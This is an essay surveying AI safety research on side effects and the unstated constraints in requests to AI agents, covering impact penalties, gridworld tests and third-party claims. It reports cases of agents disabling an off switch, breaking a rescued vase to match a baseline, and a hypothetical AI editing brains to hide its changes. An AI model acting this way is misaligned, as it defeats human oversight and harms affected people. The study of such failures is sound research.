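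Kosoy's argument is also about how long a definition would have to be, which is different from how many constraints an agent could break. Even if defining "undesirable side effects" required a complete theory of human values, the agent at the fridge might threaten only a few of those values.

### Attributes that the objective doesn't name

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (NeurIPS 2020) gives the argument from omission a mathematical form. Its model describes the state of the world by *L* attributes, and a person's utility *U* rises with each of them. A constraint function *C* also rises with each attribute, and only states with *C* ≤ 0 are possible. The constraint works like a shared budget. Once it is used up, one attribute can increase only if another decreases. Each attribute also has a minimum below which it can't fall.

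The person gives a robot an objective that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step, staying within the budget, until the objective approaches its highest possible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the objective leaves out ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it and use the freed budget to increase an attribute in the objective.

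Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The company cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Its utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the values start at 3, 4, 5 and 7, for a total of 19, and none can fall below zero. The table shows where the system ends up if it maximises the sum of the attributes the company names.

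| Attributes that the objective names | Final values (revenue, quality, diversity, well-being) | Total for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10.0 |
| Revenue and quality | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 |
| Revenue, quality and diversity | 5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0 | 17.3 |
| All four | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.0 |

With these numbers, the fewer attributes an objective names, the worse off the company ends up, and omitting any attribute leaves it worse off than at the start. The losses may not appear immediately. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had the system optimise revenue and quality, total utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. Optimising any other pair of attributes also led to a loss in the end.

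Their more general theorem is that, under certain conditions, leaving out a single attribute is enough to push the person's utility below any given level, provided that this attribute can fall far enough. The main condition is that a large change to the world in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if utility and cost each add up separately across attributes, costs don't shrink towards zero, and the benefit of each further unit of an attribute, relative to its cost, falls towards zero. The company then gains less and less from additional revenue, while the system keeps sacrificing other things to get it.

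In the model, a narrower objective can omit more of what the principal cares about, but "narrower" means that the objective names fewer attributes, which isn't any of the three senses of breadth. "Increase donations" is a broad mandate for a charity's agent, yet it names only one attribute, the amount of money raised. A long, detailed request for a single letter might name ten. So although the theorem seems to favor broad requests over narrow ones, it counts against the charity's broad mandate at least as much as against a small chore.

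Several of the model's assumptions also fit a small chore poorly. The objective must always increase with the attributes it names, so the robot can never have done enough, whereas the task of sending 50 receipts is complete once they are sent. Soares's argument about probability could make this assumption fit, because an agent that always keeps trying to raise its probability of success is never done either. The model also assumes that all attributes draw on one budget, that the robot can affect every one of them, and that nobody stops it or changes its objective.

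Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relax some of these assumptions. In one variant, the person can switch off the robot or give it a new objective at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the robot may waste resources, because it could ruin an unnamed attribute for a tiny gain in a named one, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If the robot gives up one attribute only to gain another, the person can make steady progress by naming the attributes that matter most at the moment and updating the list as the world changes, provided the robot works slowly enough for the person to react. A series of short assignments can therefore be safe in this model even though each one is incomplete, which supports keeping tasks small.

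In another variant, the robot keeps every unnamed attribute at its starting value. Any gain in the stated objective then makes the person better off, however much the objective omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell see this as support in principle for low-impact designs, though they warn that it is hard to make a robot preserve a large and unknown set of attributes. But a robot that can't affect those attributes would achieve the same result without such a design.

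### Conditions that the agent cannot break

This last variant contains the main reply to the case. Most of the conditions that a narrow request leaves unsaid make no difference, because the agent has no means of breaking them. The diner needn't forbid a steak the size of a football pitch, since no kitchen could cook one. Every condition matters with the Outcome Pump, which can use any route that physics allows. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* begins with three kinds of genie, and its claim that no wish is safe applies to only one of them. Another kind shares the wisher's judgement, and he describes the third as not very powerful or intelligent.

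Research on reinforcement learning also supports this. Krakovna and colleagues note that a weaker learning algorithm may fail to find the loophole in a flawed specification, and may end up closer to what the designer intended. The loophole is there whichever algorithm is used, but it matters only once an agent is capable enough to exploit it.

Defenders of this argument can answer that people are bad at telling which unstated conditions matter. The designers of the block-stacking task presumably didn't expect the arm to flip the block, or they would have changed the reward. A condition can also start to matter while the request stays the same. Someone who types "tidy up this folder" every week may not notice that an update has given the agent access to the backups.

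The reply also covers less than it first seems to, because it mostly deals with the steak in concrete but not with Lieber's list. The domestic is quite capable of keeping the change, spoiling the meat or eating it on the way home, so even a small errand has unstated constraints that he could break. The housekeeper can leave them unsaid because she trusts his character, not because he lacks the ability to break them. An agent with a payment card and a grocery account could break most of the same constraints, and its principal may know much less about its character.

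So a narrow request leaves endless things unsaid, but far fewer of them are live constraints, and you can't tell how many from its wording. If the housekeeper also gave the domestic the key to the family safe, the same request to "fetch some soupmeat" would carry more live constraints.

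## The case that constraints follow what the agent can do

Some writers on AI safety think that unstated constraints multiply mainly because the agent can do more. On this view, a condition needs stating only if the agent can break it, so the list gets longer as the agent gains tools, permissions and skill, even if the request stays the same. For example, an agent sent for soup has more constraints to respect if it also holds the key to the safe.

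Suppose the manager of a small firm tells an agent to "filter the spam out of this account". If the agent can only move messages into a spam folder, the worst it can do is hide a genuine one. If it can also delete messages for good, the manager would want it to keep copies. If it can send mail, it must not reply to the spammers, because a reply would confirm that someone reads the account. If it has access to the firm's mail server, it could block all mail from abroad for the whole staff. Greater skill can also add unstated constraints, since a capable enough agent could use the password-reset links that arrive in the inbox to get into the manager's other accounts without being given any new permission.

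Let *A* be the set of courses of action open to the agent, and let *L*(*A*) be its live constraints, the conditions that at least one of those courses would break. If the agent gains new actions and loses none, then almost by definition *L*(*A*) either grows or stays the same. It stays the same if, for example, a new tool only adds a second way to delete the same files. The open questions are how fast the list grows and whether a principal can avoid having to write it.

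### Conditions that multiply with power

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, apply the argument to systems far more powerful than an email assistant. Their example goals are making paperclips, filtering the spam in an account and curing one person's cancer. A weak AI would probably pursue all three as people intend. A very powerful one could filter the spam by shutting down the internet, or remove the cancer by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body.

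The usual remedy is to add safety conditions to the goal, beginning with "don't kill anyone". Armstrong and Levinstein argue that as the AI's influence over the world increases, people have to expand these conditions to cover imprisonment and the loss of happiness, perceived liberty or free will. That order makes some sense, since an agent needs far more power to make a whole population feel less free than to cause one death. But they give examples of this growth without measuring it. They also compare a weak AI with one that could take over the planet, so we can learn little from their comparison about what happens when an owner gives an agent access to a calendar or a payment card.

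*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an early research agenda on accidents in machine learning, describes a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. The designer could add a penalty for that, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to identify every such disruption in advance.

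Amodei and colleagues argue that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment", so an agent optimising it might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage. They expect side effects to be much more likely in complex environments, but they also think systems that only make recommendations can do relatively little harm compared with systems that control machinery directly. The size of the environment therefore matters to the extent that the agent can affect it. A robot bolted to the floor next to the box it has to move could ignore most of the room without endangering anything there.

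An agent's own actions can also add to the unstated constraints it has to respect. Amodei and colleagues would prefer that a cleaning robot leave its water bucket outside when it enters a room of delicate electronic equipment, whether or not it plans to do any washing in there. Before the robot fetched the bucket, it could not easily have broken the constraint "don't wet the electronics."

Counting an agent's actions, however, is a poor way to estimate how much damage it could do. Amodei and colleagues consider penalising *empowerment*, a measure of how precisely an agent's actions control its future situation. If an agent can only choose whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million houses, it has at most one bit of empowerment, because a choice between two options can't give more. But an agent has a great deal of empowerment if someone nearby writes down everything it does,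 even if its actions have little other effect. The penalty could even lead an agent to smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later. So if constraints follow what the agent can do, they depend on how much its actions can affect, and one powerful tool may add more constraints than twenty weak ones.

### One penalty in place of a list

One response is to withhold tools the task doesn't need. Another is to let the agent keep them but penalise change in general. Arbital's *Low impact* explains why this might work better than a list of forbidden effects. A list covers only the effects its writer thought of, so it can fail when the AI becomes able to affect something new, while a penalty on all large effects would still apply. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a general solution would let designers specify only what the agent should do.

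Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's utility as *U* = *u* − μ*R*, where *u* measures success at the task, *R* measures the agent's impact, and μ sets the weight given to impact. They measure impact by comparing the world with one in which the agent was never switched on. They cap *u* so that no amount of success can justify an enormous impact.

One of their proposals for *R* describes the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI must keep the probabilities of all these facts close to what they would be without it. Few of the facts need to matter to anyone. They hope that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them.

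A penalty on all large changes also blocks the ones people want. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, a low-impact AI would not help aim a laser at it, because saving the planet would be a large change. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using two AIs, each of which supplies one coordinate on the assumption that the other is switched off. Each AI therefore expects the laser to miss anyway, so supplying a correct coordinate counts as having little impact. The scheme fails if the AIs can move around and notice each other.

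Setting μ is difficult too. People could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing and lower it step by step until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might do nothing for a million steps and then do something dangerous at the next, with no safe range in between.

### A vase that the robot can walk around

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turn the idea into a measure that a program can calculate. They want an agent to walk around a vase that stands on its shortest route, but to break eggs if its task is to make an omelette. At each step the agent receives

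*r* − β × *d*,

where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* is the penalty for side effects and β sets the weight of the penalty.

To find *d*, the program compares the current state of the world with a *baseline*, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action. It then asks how much harder the action has made it to reach each possible state *s*:

*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*), 0)

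The sum runs over all *N* possible states. In the simplest version, for a world without chance, *R*(*x*, *s*) is 1 if the agent can ever get from *x* to *s* and 0 if it can't. The max penalizes the agent for making states less reachable but doesn't reward it for making others more reachable. In another version, *R* is smaller the more steps the agent needs to get from *x* to *s*.

In a simple example, a robot in a room with five squares starts on square A and has to reach square B. The direct route takes two steps and crosses a middle square, where a vase stands. The detour, through squares C and D, takes three steps. While the vase is intact, the robot can be on A, B, C or D. Once it has broken the vase, it can be on any of the five squares, so the room has nine possible states. The table shows how each kind of move affects the number of states the robot can still reach.

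| Move | States within reach if the robot had stood still | States within reach after the move | Penalty *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any step of the detour | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| From A onto the vase | 9 | 5 | 4/9 |
| From the broken vase to B | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Suppose that reaching B earns 50 points, each step subtracts 1, and β is 10. The direct route earns 50 − 2 − 4.4 = 43.6 points and the detour earns 47, so the robot walks around the vase without anyone having to mention it in the reward. If breaking eggs carried the same penalty of 4.4 and an omelette earned 50 points, the robot would still break the eggs. But it would smash the vase to save a step if β were 2, and it would never make the omelette if β were 200.

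An older kind of penalty depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, so it is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues' formula distinguishes them, but not by much. If a room holds a hundred vases, breaking the first puts half of the possible arrangements out of reach, and breaking the second removes half of those that remain. In the simplest version of the formula, breaking the tenth adds only about a thousandth of the maximum penalty. A principal would insist on a hundred conditions, one for each vase. The formula covers them all without a list, but it gives a robot that has already broken nine vases very little reason to avoid breaking the rest.

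### How the measure did in tests

The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in worlds the size of a small board game. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner while the agent walks to its goal. When the penalty was based on how far the world had moved from its starting state, agents using relative reachability took the sushi off the belt, because once the diner ate it, the change could not be reversed.

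Comparing the world with one in which the agent had never acted caused a different problem. An agent earned its reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a moving belt, then put the vase back on the belt so that it would break, as it would have if the agent had never acted. The stepwise baseline avoids this by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment. It also simulates what would happen next if the agent stopped acting, so putting a vase on a moving belt counts against the agent before the vase falls.

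With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability did well in all three main tests. One came from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small worlds for testing safety. In it, an agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner. Agents without a penalty took that route, while agents with the relative reachability penalty took a longer one that left the box where they could move it again.

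Krakovna and colleagues gave the method an advantage in their tests by choosing, for each world, the value of β that gave the best results by the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. In a real office, someone who knew those preferences well enough to tune β would already know much about which side effects to forbid.

In another test, the agent could disable an off switch. With the never-acted baseline, it disabled the switch to reach its goal when the penalty counted only losses. It left the switch alone when the penalty counted every change, but penalizing every change also makes it harder for an agent to improve anything. Krakovna and colleagues had no result of their own for the stepwise baseline in that world. They also point out that doing nothing is not always a harmless comparison. If an agent driving on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash, so the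 agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

The exact calculation compares every pair of states, which is impossible in anything much larger than these toy worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports progress with a related method, Attainable Utility Preservation, which penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue a randomly generated goal unrelated to its task. The test worlds were large, randomly generated and based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. With a penalty based on just one random goal, the agent finished its task and avoided many side effects.

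That is still far from an office or a company's servers. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, judged impact penalties promising for some types of side effect, with important problems unsolved. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, combines an extension of Attainable Utility Preservation with separate terms for deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch and telling the truth. The general penalty has therefore shortened the list of explicit conditions in this design but hasn't replaced it.

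### Safer means and better judgement

A larger set of actions also contains safer ways of doing the job. If someone walled off squares C and D, the robot in the five-square room would have to break the vase or stay where it was. The detour through those squares lets the robot do its job without breaking the vase, though the condition "don't break the vase" still applies because the robot can still break it. Similarly, an agent that can archive messages as well as delete them has a harmless way to clear an inbox.

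This objection doesn't shorten the list of constraints, but it undermines the inference that a longer list makes an agent more dangerous. More tools give an agent more constraints it could break but also more ways to avoid breaking them, and only experiments can show which effect is larger. The answer will also depend on whether the agent has any reason to prefer the safer means. For example, the robot without a penalty could have taken the detour but would still have gone through the vase.

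A more capable agent may also understand better what people want. In his exchange with Yudkowsky on Arbital about agents that predict their users' answers, Christiano thought such an agent would not need to understand all of human value to predict that a user would not give instructions that lead to the user's own death. He also thought that a program could learn to recognise most instructions that a person would strongly object to, and that prediction errors would mostly lead to harmless failures.

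Yudkowsky replied with a story about ten barrels whose contents a person can see and an AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth holds white balls, and the AI predicts "red" again. The mistake seems ridiculous to the person, but the guess was reasonable given the AI's evidence. A skilled agent could misjudge a new kind of situation in the same way, and an agent with more reach encounters more of them.

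A more skilled agent may also find new ways around a penalty. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that becomes able to edit people's brains so that they don't notice the changes it has made. Still, an agent that acts on what it understands doesn't need the condition spelled out. This may be the more important of the two objections for current agents, which understand ordinary instructions well.

### Whether impact can be defined without values

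Christiano doubted that a general penalty could spare people from explaining what they care about, though that prospect is what makes it attractive. In the same exchange, he wrote that he saw little hope of formulating an instruction like "do no harm" without predicting what the user would describe as harm. John Wentworth made much the same objection to limited impact in the discussion of the strawberry task.

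Armstrong came to a similar conclusion about his own proposals in a later post, *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*. He imagines a "low-impact" AI with only four possible outputs. Three of them turn on coloured lights, and its makers can't remember whether the fourth turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war. Most people would call the AI low-impact only if the fourth output is the light. But someone could write a utility function under which a yellow light in that room is an unimaginable catastrophe, and by that standard the war is the low-impact choice. Armstrong's point is that a purely formal definition can't rule out this absurd function.

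He makes the same complaint about designs that preserve vases and penalise irreversible changes. Strictly speaking, every change is irreversible, so such a design needs a reason to protect the vase and not the convection currents in the air. In the five-square room, the choice of states settled this implicitly, because the states recorded whether the vase was intact and ignored the air. If they had also recorded the air, the robot would have incurred a penalty for the detour too. Amodei and colleagues noted the difficulty in 2016, writing that how a designer represents the world could determine whether a spinning fan counts as constant or as constantly changing.

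Krakovna and colleagues accept part of this. They note that people value some states much more than others and suggest giving each state a weight, which the agent could learn from human feedback. *Be Considerate* (2021) adds that an effect can be good for one party and bad for another, so the weights would also depend on whose values the designer consults.

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that avoiding needless effects, though not easy to specify, was still "plausibly a LOT easier" to specify than the whole of human value. He gave the example of an AI asked to make a burrito. It would have to avoid affecting things unnecessarily and tell the user about any large effects it expected. It wouldn't have to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society, or whether making the burrito was truly right. Yudkowsky accepted that such an AI would avoid some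 harmless effects and ask some pointless questions. He also said that a naive version would end with the AI rearranging the whole universe to minimise its "impact". Christiano remained sceptical that this was an easier problem at all.

Arbital's *Low impact* shows why a simple definition of low impact is hard to find. An AI that cures cancer with as little impact as possible might kill enough people to keep the death rate constant. Its designers could prevent this by exempting all the consequences of a successful cure from the penalty on impact, but the same exemption for an AI that paints cars pink would allow paint made of tiny self-copying machines. People welcome the fall in deaths but would hate the machines. To make the penalty reflect that difference, the designers would need the knowledge of values that it was supposed to make unnecessary.

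Armstrong's later position lies between the two. He thinks a low-impact agent needs some human preferences, and that supplying them is much harder than the rest of the problem but strictly easier than describing everything people value. People disagree enormously about morality, but people of almost any political or religious outlook would agree that an agent should ignore the convection currents and avoid breaking the vases. A commenter on the post thought even this overstated the difficulty, because an AI that had learned to describe the world in natural terms would probably never seriously consider the yellow-light function.

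Armstrong's argument is the more convincing one when someone has to program the agent from scratch. It is weaker for language models, which already have much of the knowledge he wanted to supply. No one needs to tell a current model that a vase matters more than a draught. But someone may still have to tell it that this manager wants to keep every message from one difficult customer, because general knowledge of human values wouldn't reveal that.

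For such cases, Arbital suggests a more modest use of an impact measure, which could sort a plan's side effects by size so that the people in charge can approve or reject the large ones before the agent acts. They would then not have to foresee those effects when they wrote the request. But an agent with more reach would have more large effects to report, so they would have more to review each time they gave it another tool.

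## The case that constraints follow who is affected

An agent told to "restart the computer" on its user's own laptop has little to protect except the user's unsaved work. On a server shared by forty colleagues, the same command could stop one person's overnight calculation, ruin another's backup and take down a website customers are using. On this view, the number of constraints grows with the number of people an agent's actions affect, because each person has their own claims on how the agent acts.

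Unstated constraints can also grow with the number of people who receive a message. Suppose a clerk in a school district tells an agent to "send a reminder about Friday's vaccinations". If the reminder goes to one mother, the agent has little to avoid beyond sending it to the wrong address. If it goes to 5,000 families, the agent must not show parents one another's addresses or pester those who have already refused. It must also not tell a father where his child will be on Friday if a court has forbidden him contact.

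The clerk would insist on all of this but may never have heard of the court order. People usually know what they want to protect for themselves, even if they forget to mention it, but they know much less about what others need. Some of these constraints therefore go unstated because the principal doesn't know they exist.

### Why an outsider's claim binds the agent

An unstated constraint is a condition that the principal would insist on, so it isn't obvious that strangers' interests create any. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two meanings of calling an AI system aligned. A system has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to anyone else. It has *social alignment* if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

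The gap between the two comes from *externalities*, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them and aren't compensated. An operator who doesn't bear these costs has no direct reason to avoid them. Korinek and Balwit give the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network and finds that it increases political polarisation. In one version, Mark is dismayed because he had given the system too narrow a goal. In the other, he carries on as before. The public suffers the same harm in both, but only the dismayed Mark left out a condition he would have insisted on. Any constraint that the indifferent Mark's system breaks belongs to society.

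The claims of outsiders become unstated constraints only if the principal has some reason to honour them. Many principals care about other people. The law and social norms also bind the operators of AI systems and, as Korinek and Balwit put it, the systems themselves "by extension". For example, a civilian may not kill anyone, and therefore may not program a robot to do it.

The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, gives even a selfish principal a reason to protect the people an agent deals with. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that computer scientists usually consider only the agent and whoever sets its objective, while agency law also considers the third party with whom the agent deals. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains why the law protects this third party. If principals could keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disown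 the rest, nobody could rely on an agent's word, and principals would find it much harder to extend their business through agents.

That argument works for principals as a group, but a single principal could still gain by cheating while others maintain general trust in agents, so the rule needs legal force. According to *AI Agents and the Law*, a third party can also sue an agent who exceeds its authority and causes a loss. But Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that such penalties can deter software, which doesn't by default value money or freedom. With an AI agent, the restraint has to come from its design, its instructions or the people accountable for it.

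Kolt argues that aligning one agent with one person is too narrow a goal. An agent that runs an online shop might satisfy its owner while charging some customers unfairly high prices or stocking products that do great environmental damage. Kolt wants agents to promote a wider range of interests but leaves open whose interests those should be. The question is difficult when, for example, a customer's agent negotiates a price with a seller's agent and the same company developed and runs both.

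Kolt looks for guidance in the law on agents with several principals, such as the rule that a trustee may have to treat all the beneficiaries of a trust impartially. That rule covers people the trustee serves. A stranger whose name appears in a shared file has a weaker claim, perhaps only that the agent shouldn't publish the name.

Some people whom an agent badly affects have no claim that it must respect. Korinek and Balwit describe two corporations that compete using AI systems, so when one company's system improves, the other loses customers. This is a large externality, but society accepts it because competition benefits consumers. An agent that helps a bakery win customers from ten rivals must compete lawfully, as it would against one rival, but it doesn't take on a new constraint for each rival it affects.

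People who do have a claim may have no way to make it known. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clear signs of effects on third parties in 30 of the items it examined. The systems rarely notified those people or gave them a way to challenge what the agent had done. The paper notes that the person who grants permission is often not the one who needs a remedy. This separation also makes it harder for an agent to learn the constraints beforehand. An agent can ask the clerk what the clerk wants, but asking 5,000 families whether it may message them would itself require messaging them.

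### The next cook in a shared kitchen

*Be Considerate*, which appeared in its final form in 2022, is an early attempt to make an agent take other people into account without a list of their claims. One of its settings is a kitchen of the kind that university students share. A single agent learns by trial and error how to prepare a meal, and someone else uses the kitchen afterwards. The impact penalty in the five-square room depended on what the agent itself could still reach. Here the agent's reward depends on what *others* can still achieve:

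*r* = α₁ × *r*₁ + γ × Σ αᵢ × E[*V*ᵢ(*s*′)]

The agent earns *r*₁ for its own task. It receives the sum only when it finishes, leaving the world in final state *s*′. For each party *i*, *V*ᵢ(*s*′) is the total reward the party can expect to collect from then on. E is an average over the agent's guesses about what that party wants, and γ reduces the value of later rewards. The weights α are "caring coefficients", which set how much the agent cares about itself and each of the others. If every weight except α₁ is zero, the agent ignores everyone else.

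In one experiment, an agent's cooking contaminated the kitchen with peanuts. One cleaning step was enough for most people, but the next cook had an allergy and needed the kitchen disinfected, which took two steps. An agent with no concern for others left the mess, and the next cook couldn't prepare a meal. Another agent, trained with a method based on work by Krakovna, valued the future as if it would be the next cook. It took only the first step, which was not enough. A third agent, which did consider others, took both steps, and the next cook could start without any extra work.

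The result for the salt was similar, on a smaller scale. The agent that imagined itself as the next cook was tall and put the salt on the top shelf, so the shorter person who came next needed an extra step to get it. These results support the idea that people bring their own constraints. The recipe and the kitchen were the same for everyone, but what counted as leaving the kitchen in order depended on who came next.

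An agent can also help another a great deal while losing very little itself. In an experiment from the 2021 preprint of *Be Considerate*, two agents each have to build a box in a factory that opens with a single key. When the first agent considered only its own reward, it left with the key and scored −24, while the other was stranded and scored −123. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by one point and raised the other's by 90, to −33. The first agent therefore returned the key whenever it gave the other's reward more than a ninetieth of the weight it gave its own.

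*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) applies a related idea to programs that work out a sequence of steps in advance. It defines harmful side effects by how a plan affects other agents' ability to act.

All the tests in *Be Considerate* took place in small grid worlds, and in most of them the agent knew exactly what the next party would want. It knew about the allergy, for instance, but the school district's agent wouldn't know about the court order, and the formula can't protect a claim missing from the agent's guesses. The preprint states that it doesn't address how to obtain a realistic set of guesses. If the guesses are wrong, the agent may do harm while its reward indicates that everyone is well served.

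### How fast the list grows

Each new party adds a term to the formula but not always a new constraint. Nearly all the families on the school's list want accurate information and want the school to keep their addresses private, while only a few have a court order. How quickly the constraints multiply therefore depends on how much the parties' norms overlap.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that all parties share ten norms and that each party has two more that nobody else shares. With *n* parties, there are 10 + 2*n* distinct constraints and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parties whose claims might conflict. If the parties had only the ten common norms, there would be ten constraints regardless of *n*, but the agent would still have to apply each one to each party.

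| Parties | Distinct constraints | Pairs whose claims may conflict | Distinct constraints if all norms are shared | Occasions for applying the shared norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 50 | 110 | 1,225 | 10 | 500 |

If each party has two norms of its own, going from one party to fifty multiplies the number of constraints by about nine. The number doesn't change if the parties share the same norms, though the agent has more chances to break them. It could reveal 5,000 addresses, for example, but it would break the same rule each time. Someone who recorded how often agents broke a constraint might see more failures with a longer mailing list and wrongly conclude that the number of constraints had grown too.

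Real cases lie between these extremes. A solicitor's clients each have their own confidences and deadlines, so fifty clients could easily add a hundred norms. Families on a mailing list mostly fall into groups, such as those who have refused the vaccine or those who need a translation. If the 5,000 families formed twelve groups with two special norms each, the total would be 34, whereas two norms for every family would make it 10,010. The total therefore depends more on how many different kinds of people are affected than on how many people are, and one unusual person can add more norms than a thousand people from groups already counted.

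The ten common norms may not stay common either. Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less, because a small community can settle questions that divide a nation or humanity as a whole. When a norm loses general support, it becomes specific to the people who still hold it, and the agent then has to find out who they are. A general rule to respect what each person has asked for might cover all such cases, but it could be counted as one constraint or as a hundred.

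The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of constraints, but it is only an upper limit on the number of actual conflicts. Two families who receive separate letters have almost no reason to conflict, while users of one server can easily conflict because it is either running or not. If one user needs a restart tonight to install a security fix and another needs the machine to run until morning, the agent can't satisfy both, and it can't determine from the instruction "restart the computer" whose need the principal would put first.

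*Be Considerate* includes a small conflict of this kind. Three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden that belongs to one of them, who loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. An agent that gave the owner's reward the same weight as its own walked around the garden. When the weight was ten times as large, the agent gave up 50 points to build a fence that kept the third agent out, because it now counted the owner's loss as 200 points. The third agent then had to take the longer way. The outcome depended on a weight the experimenters had chosen.

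It also depends on numbers that are hard to compare between people. If the owner's loss counted as 2,000 points instead of 20, even the agent with equal weights would have built the fence. *Be Considerate* acknowledges that different parties' rewards may be on very different scales and that the right weights may be hard to find.

Counting pairs can also miss conflicts among three or more people. Korinek and Balwit recall Condorcet's result that majority votes need not produce a consistent ranking. Suppose Ana's order of preference for the restart is tonight, tomorrow, Sunday. Ben's is tomorrow, Sunday, tonight, and Chloe's is Sunday, tonight, tomorrow. Two of the three prefer tonight to tomorrow, two prefer tomorrow to Sunday, and two prefer Sunday to tonight. Votes between pairs of dates therefore don't settle which date the agent should choose, so the principal has to supply a rule for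 deciding.

### Whether affected parties are a separate factor

One could object that this view repeats the previous one, because an agent affects people only through its actions. An agent confined to a private folder can't break anyone else's constraints, however many people exist. In the earlier notation, a person's claim belongs to *L*(*A*), the agent's live constraints, only if some course of action in *A* would break it.

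Surveillance is a good example for this side. Korinek and Balwit note that when watching people took a lot of labour, governments watched only high-value targets, such as suspected serious criminals. A law against mass surveillance would have been redundant. AI systems can now do much of this work cheaply, so new limits have become necessary. People had the same interest in privacy before, but it became a constraint in practice because the watchers could do more.

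But *L* also depends on which conditions the principal would insist on, and these can change while *A* stays the same. In the shared kitchen, if a cook with an allergy replaces one without, the agent needs to disinfect the kitchen, although it has gained no tool, permission or skill. Similarly, a restart that would have bothered nobody at 8:59 can destroy a colleague's work after she logs in at nine.

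Constraints can grow with either the available actions or the number of people affected while the other stays the same. In the earlier example of the private folder, access to the backup drive added a condition although it affected nobody else. Neither factor adds constraints entirely on its own, however, since a claim constrains the agent only if someone holds it and the agent can violate it.

A defender of the objection could describe actions more finely, so that "restart the server while Ana is working" and "restart the server while it is idle" are different actions, and Ana's arrival gives the agent a new one. This is coherent, but it makes the objection true by definition. It also hides the fact that the agent's permissions stay the same when Ana arrives, so an administrator who reads them will not see that a restart has become harmful.

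The practical remedies differ for the same reason. An administrator can limit an agent's actions once, by removing its permission to restart machines or send mail. The people it affects keep changing without anyone touching its settings, as colleagues start storing files on a server or parents join a mailing list. Someone has to keep checking who they are, or the agent has to check before it acts, for example by looking at who is logged in. Giving the agent a separate copy of the system reduces both the actions available to it and the number of people it affects, so it is a sensible precaution but a poor way to find out which factor caused the trouble. A test that compares shared with self-contained systems can separate the two factors only if the agent has the same tools in both.

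## How the way of counting constraints changes the answer

Suppose an owner tells an agent to clear out a laptop folder of twenty files, without mentioning that three of them are the only copies of something the owner needs. If we count general rules, the owner has left one constraint unstated, which is to destroy nothing irreplaceable. If we count each forbidden combination of deletions as a constraint, there are 917,504. The agent can choose among 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations, including deleting nothing, and only 2¹⁷ (131,072) of them leave all three files alone. If we instead measure how much the owner would have to write to rule out every bad deletion, one sentence naming the three files is enough.

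People who disagree about broad and narrow requests often have different quantities of this kind in mind.

### Norms, forbidden plans and descriptions

*Norms* are general conditions such as "destroy nothing irreplaceable", and counting them comes closest to counting what the owner might add to the request. But norms have no natural unit. The owner could split this norm into separate ones for contracts, photographs and tax records, which would turn one constraint into three without protecting anything more.

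Counting *forbidden plans* avoids this problem, but the number depends on things the owner doesn't care about. Adding one more replaceable file to the folder would double it to 1,835,008, although the owner would have no more instructions to give. If the owner had told the agent to delete one file of its choice, there would be twenty plans, three of them forbidden. By this measure the broad request has about 300,000 times as many constraints as the narrow one, yet the same three files are at risk in both. This count measures how many ways the agent can go wrong, which can change even when the owner has left out the same amount.

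*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* explains why nobody could write such a list. Forbidding the Outcome Pump's bad routes one by one would require what Yudkowsky calls a giant lookup table, with a judgement for every path that events could take. People foresee what a plan would lead to and reject it if they don't want that result, rather than consulting such a table. Chess programs similarly work without a stored move for every possible position.

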